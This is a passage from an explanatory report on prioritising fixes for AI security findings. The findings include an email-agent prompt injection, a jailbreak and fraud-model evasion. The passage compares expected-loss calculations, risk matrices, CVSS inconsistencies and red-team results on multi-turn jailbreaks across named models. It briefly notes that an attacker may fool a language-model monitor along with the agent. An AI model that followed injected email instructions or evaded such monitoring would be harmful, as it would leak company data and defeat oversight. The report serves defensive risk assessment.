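D rarely costs the company anything, even when it works. The team estimates that a success has a 1% chance of leading to a $50 million loss, which gives an expected loss of $500,000 per success. That 1% depends largely on the jailbreak's capability gain.

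Ranking by success rate gives A, D, C, B, and ranking by expected loss gives the exact reverse, B, C, D, A. An exact reversal would be a coincidence in practice, but its causes are common. Few people bother with an attack that gains them little, even if it nearly always works, while a 2% success rate is enough for someone who can send thousands of emails.

### Ranking fixes instead of flaws

Expected loss shows where the risk is, but not how much of it money can remove. Suppose each finding has one available fix:

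| Fix for | Cost | Share of risk removed | Loss avoided in a year | Loss avoided per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $200,000 | 90% | $1,800,000 | $9.00 |
| D | $100,000 | 50% | $150,000 | $1.50 |
| C | $100,000 | 20% | $90,000 | $0.90 |
| A | $300,000 | 50% | $4,750 | $0.02 |

The order by return on spending is B, D, C, A. C causes a larger expected loss than D, but C's fix removes only a fifth of that loss. The fix also costs more than it saves in the first year, so it is worth buying only if it keeps working for longer. A's fix would take 63 years to pay for itself.

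Even this list can lead to bad purchases when two fixes block the same attacks. Suppose the fix for B stops the agent from sending files outside the company without approval. For another $200,000, the team could also buy an injection filter that removes 80% of B's risk. On its own, the filter avoids $8 of loss per dollar, which puts it second on the list. But once the approval rule is in place, only $200,000 of B's risk remains, and the filter would remove at most $160,000. A team with $400,000 that works down the list would buy both fixes for B and avoid $1.96 million in losses. If it bought the approval rule and the fixes for C and D instead, it would avoid $2.04 million.

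Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, argues more generally that working down a priority list does not reduce risk as much as possible when the benefits of different fixes are uncertain and correlated. He recommends choosing the best set of fixes instead. With four findings, a team can compare every set within its budget by hand.

### Catastrophic losses and attackers who move

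A 0.6% chance of losing $50 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $300,000. A company with $20 million in reserves could pay $300,000 every year, but a $50 million loss would bankrupt it. Its directors might therefore set a ceiling, such as a 0.5% yearly chance of losing more than $20 million. D exceeds that ceiling at 0.6%, and fixing it would lower the chance to 0.3%. The team would have to fix D first, although a dollar spent on B avoids six times as much expected loss.

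B stays far below the ceiling if its attempts succeed independently, because the team expects about 100 successes a year and it would take 1,000 to lose $20 million. But if one injection worked every time, an attacker could reuse it and reach 1,000 quickly. The decision about D could also change, because D would fall just under the ceiling if the chance of the $50 million loss were 0.8% instead of 1%.

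Fixing B may also make C worse, because attackers adapt. If half of B's 5,000 yearly attempts move to C, the fraud model, and do as well as the attempts already made there, C's expected loss rises from $450,000 to $562,500. B's fix is still well worth the money, because the total loss falls by about $1.69 million. But C's fix would now avoid $112,500 of loss for $100,000, so it would pay for itself within a year, which it did not before. D's fix still ranks ahead of C's unless the attackers who move are also more skilled. If C's overall success rate rose to 40%, C's and D's fixes would give the same return.

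### Risk matrices and ordinal scores

Many organizations use a risk matrix instead of these estimates. The matrix is a grid with bands of frequency along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

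One reason is that the cells are wide. If each band covers a factor of ten, the cell for 10 to 100 successes a year at $1,000 to $10,000 each contains expected annual losses from $10,000 to $1 million. The cell for the next frequency band up starts at $100,000. A finding in the higher cell can therefore have a tenth of the expected loss of one in the lower cell.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which a US military standard leads to this kind of mistake. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the highest frequency band, but an ounce counts as negligible, so the first machine gets a medium rating and the second a high one. Yet the first machine leaks 52.5 pounds a week, over five times as much as the second.

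Narrower bands make such errors smaller but can't remove them. Hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a more frequent hazard must be less severe to have the same expected loss. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that no cell edge can follow this curve, since the edges are all horizontal or vertical. Cox also set out three modest consistency rules, including that every hazard rated high must be a greater risk than every hazard rated low. A 3 × 3 matrix with three ratings obeys all three rules only if the left column and bottom row are low, the top right corner is high, and the other three cells are medium.

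That matrix would be useless to the marketplace. If its bands evenly divide scales that run up to 3,000 successes a year and $50 million per success, all four findings get a low rating. C is frequent but mild, D is severe but rare, and A and B are low on both scales.

Matrices do worst when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes Cox's example of this, in which a hazard's frequency is a fixed number minus its severity. Suppose that number is 0.75 and both scales run from 0 to 1, divided at 0.5. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both scales is rated low, and its risk is 0.375 × 0.375, or about 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.065. In this example, every hazard rated medium is a smaller risk than every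 hazard rated low, so using the matrix to compare a medium hazard with a low one is worse than tossing a coin.

Vatanpour and colleagues then looked for the problem in real data on 12 infections that can spread through blood transfusions. The rarer infections did tend to be more severe, with a correlation of −0.81. The low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but no infection in it posed a greater risk than any rated medium. Misrankings of that kind appeared only when the researchers added artificial infections that followed the same trend. They concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions but not to drive them. That seems right for sorting a long list into rough groups, but a team choosing between C and D, whose expected losses differ by a factor of 1.5, needs a more precise method.

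Some teams number the bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. Krisper objects that the numbers only show the order of the bands, so their product has no meaning. The choice of numbers can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one finding has very high frequency and very low severity, and another has low frequency and medium severity. With the numbers 1 to 5, the first scores 5 × 1 = 5 and the second 2 × 3 = 6. With 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which Krisper lists as a common alternative, the first scores 16 × 1 = 16 and the second 2 × 4 = 8. If each band is ten times the one below, the team should number the bands 1 to 5 and add the two numbers instead, as the CJS scale does with its points.

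### Raters and systems that disagree

A ranking also depends on who does the rating. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate common software flaws. For all five flaws on which the study examined Scope, about 60% of the raters chose "unchanged" and 40% "changed". At that split, two random raters would agree only about 52% of the time. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people about Scope, "you get 10 coin tosses". Scope also accounted for most of the gap between Microsoft's and the National Vulnerability Database's scores for the Copilot flaw.

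Participants also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. When 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% put at least one in a different severity band. For individual flaws, the share who changed their minds ranged from 34% to 56%. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but people who knew the official rules for awkward cases did better. A team can therefore expect more from writing down how to treat such cases than from hiring more experienced raters. Findings about AI systems probably produce even more disagreement, since the CVSS questions fit them less well.

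Changing the scoring system can change the ranking as much as changing the rater. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) applied CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and Microsoft's exploitability index to the same software flaws. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) report in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* that only five of the 600 flaws made the top 100 in all four systems. Four random top-100 lists would share about half a flaw on average, so the systems agree more than chance would predict, but too little for a team to treat them as interchangeable.

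Hellsten and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and a commercial system on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers broke into in 2015, and again found that the systems disagreed substantially. They disagree partly because they measure different things. EPSS gives equipment in power substations very low scores because criminals can't easily make money from attacking it, although a successful attack could cut off electricity to a city. A team that ranked the marketplace's findings only by how likely an attack is would also push D to the bottom.

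Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, compared rankings of software flaws with later exploitation. They reconstructed the CVSS and EPSS scores that 38,368 flaws published in 2025 had 30 days after publication, and took the top 5% (1,919 flaws) by each score. Over the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of these 38,368 flaws to its catalogue of those that attackers are known to exploit. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 of the 40 and the top 5% by CVSS included five, while a random 5% would have included about two. Twenty-one of the 40 were in neither group.

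CVSS did badly partly because so many flaws had the same score. Only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, and a tie-breaking rule based on publication date filled the other 1,678 places from a large group that scored exactly 9.8. No other tie-breaking rule would have caught more than nine of the 40. In the first quarter of 2026, by contrast, CVSS caught four of 11 exploited flaws and EPSS caught three, though a different tie-breaking rule could have given CVSS between one and five. Eleven cases are too few to prefer either system, and the catalogue also misses flaws whose exploitation goes unreported. Ties are a problem for AI scoring too. When a score puts most findings in the top band, the tie-breaking rule determines their order, and AIVSS rated seven of OWASP's ten examples Critical.

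### How the choice of test changes the order

Even a good formula gives a bad ranking if the success rate comes from the wrong test. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, give the full results of the Cisco tests in which Grok 4.1 Fast and Nova Micro changed places. Attackers sent each of 15 models 2,006 single messages, and also made about 470 attacks per model in conversations where they could respond to refusals. The models below are in order of their success rates for single messages:

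| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro is about half as vulnerable as Nova 2 Lite by the first test but nine times as vulnerable by the second, where Nova 2 Lite has the lowest rate of all 15 models. The two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models.

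Conley and Chang conclude that resistance to single messages doesn't predict resistance to persistent attackers. The rise for GPT-5.4 and Gemini supports this, but the fall for the Nova models is odd, because an attacker who can hold a conversation can always stop after one message and so should never be weaker. The fall must come from some other difference between the tests, such as the requests they contained or how they counted successes. That difference could also explain part of the rise for other models. Cisco is a security vendor with an interest in showing that standard tests miss threats. It warns that the order could change with more attacks or updated models. Small differences in the results table mean little, since six models had conversation rates between 11.2% and 13.5%, and with about 470 attacks each, the margin of error on each rate is around 3 points either way.

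Other developers' figures are even harder to compare. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, notes that organizations test against different informal collections of attacks. It also found that a judge's overall score can hide systematic blind spots, so it recommends testing the judge on each family of attacks separately.

If the marketplace's 2% success rate for B came from single emails, and attackers who follow up succeed nine times as often, as they did against GPT-5.4, the true rate would be 18% and the expected loss $18 million a year. The team should test B with attackers who can send several emails and react to the agent's replies, because real attackers can do both.

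### From estimates to a decision

A team can reduce its dependence on any one number by working in this order:

1. Describe the system in use and one attacker at a time. The questionnaire by Shapira and colleagues, for instance, asks how easily a chosen attacker could change the model's inputs while it is running.
2. Estimate a range for each quantity instead of a single number, and make all the estimates cover the same period.
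3. Find the quantities that could change the order of the fixes within their ranges, and measure those first.
4. Check whether any finding breaks a ceiling on catastrophic loss, then choose the set of fixes that avoids the most loss for the money.
5. Repeat the ranking after every fix, and whenever the developer updates the model, someone gives it a new permission, or a new attack becomes public.

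Suppose the marketplace's 2% success rate for B comes from two successes in 100 trials. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.2% to 7%, so B's expected loss could be anywhere from about $240,000 to $7 million. At the low end, fixing B would return about $1.10 per dollar, less than the $1.50 from fixing D. If the team ran 1,000 trials and saw 20 successes, the interval would shrink to between 1.2% and 3.1%, and fixing B would return at least $5 per dollar. Nine hundred more test emails cost very little compared with a $200,000 fix, so the team should send them first.

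No test can settle the other number, the 1% chance that the jailbreak leads to a $50 million loss, but the team can work out how wrong it would have to be to change the ranking. With everything else fixed, D's fix ranks above B's if the chance is above 6%, and below C's if the chance is below 0.6%. If the experts are 90% sure that the chance is between 0.1% and 10%, either change is possible.

Using a range also changes the expected loss. Suppose the experts consider values ten times higher and ten times lower than 1% equally plausible, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The mean is then about 2.7%, because the high values raise the average more than the low ones reduce it. D's expected loss rises from $300,000, using the best guess alone, to about $800,000. That puts D above C, and its fix returns $4 per dollar. The order of the fixes is still B, D, C, A.

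When several quantities are uncertain, Krisper recommends simulation. A program draws one value from each range, computes the year's losses, and repeats this thousands of times. The team can then plot a loss exceedance curve, which gives the probability that losses in a year will be greater than any chosen amount. A ceiling on catastrophic loss is a point on the same graph, so the team can check whether the curve passes above it. The simulation also shows how often each fix ranks first. If B's fix ranks first in 95% of the runs, there is little point in arguing further about the estimates, but if the figure is 55%, the team should take some measurements before it spends much. The result still depends on the ranges, which people often make too narrow.

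### Flaws that no training removes

Some findings will stay open however much the team spends on the model. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, told Help Net Security that guardrails "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it" (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*). The team then has to reduce the harm by limiting what the system is permitted to do, limiting who can reach it, monitoring it, or withdrawing the function. These options change different parts of the expected-loss formula, so a team can compare them on one scale if it also counts how much usefulness each one takes away.

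The comparison for the email agent might look like this, with invented costs and effects. The function is worth $1 million a year to the company.

| Treatment of B | Effect | Remaining loss a year | Yearly cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $2,000,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Limit permissions: a person approves files sent outside | Loss per success falls to $2,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
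| Limit access: the agent reads only known senders | Attempts fall to 1,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 | $900,000 |
| Monitor: staff watch for leaks and stop them | Loss per success falls to $12,000 | $1,200,000 | $150,000 | $1,350,000 |
| Withdraw the function | No attempts | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Limiting permissions is the best choice here. Withdrawing the agent would be better than leaving it as it is or relying on monitoring alone, and it would be the best choice if the agent were worth less than $400,000 a year to the company. Teams often leave withdrawal off the list because it feels like giving up, but it may be the cheapest fix for a function that few people use. Adding monitoring to the approval rule would cost $150,000 and cut the remaining loss by about $80,000, so it would not be worthwhile.

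The treatments also differ in how well they hold up when attackers adapt. Ordinary software can enforce the approval rule, and nothing written in an email will change that software. The attacker must then fool the person who approves the files, who may stop reading carefully after a hundred harmless requests. An access limit fails when an attacker takes over a known sender's account. If the monitor is another language model, the attacker may be able to fool it along with the agent. But monitoring also shows the team how many attempts there really are, an advantage the table leaves out, and the team can use that count instead of the guess of 5,000 in the next ranking.

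The best treatment depends on the finding. Withdrawing the fraud model would make C worse, because every stolen card would then get through. The company could instead require a second check on large payments, which would cap the loss from each successful attack. For A, the sensible choice is to accept a loss of $9,500 a year and reassess the finding if the number of attempts grows.

Limiting permissions does little about D, because the harm happens outside the company's systems after the attacker gets the chatbot's answer. The company could let the chatbot discuss the riskiest subjects only with customers whose identity it has checked, block those subjects for everyone, or ban accounts that probe for jailbreaks. None of these measures works once the company has published the model's parameters, because anyone can then run a copy without the restrictions.
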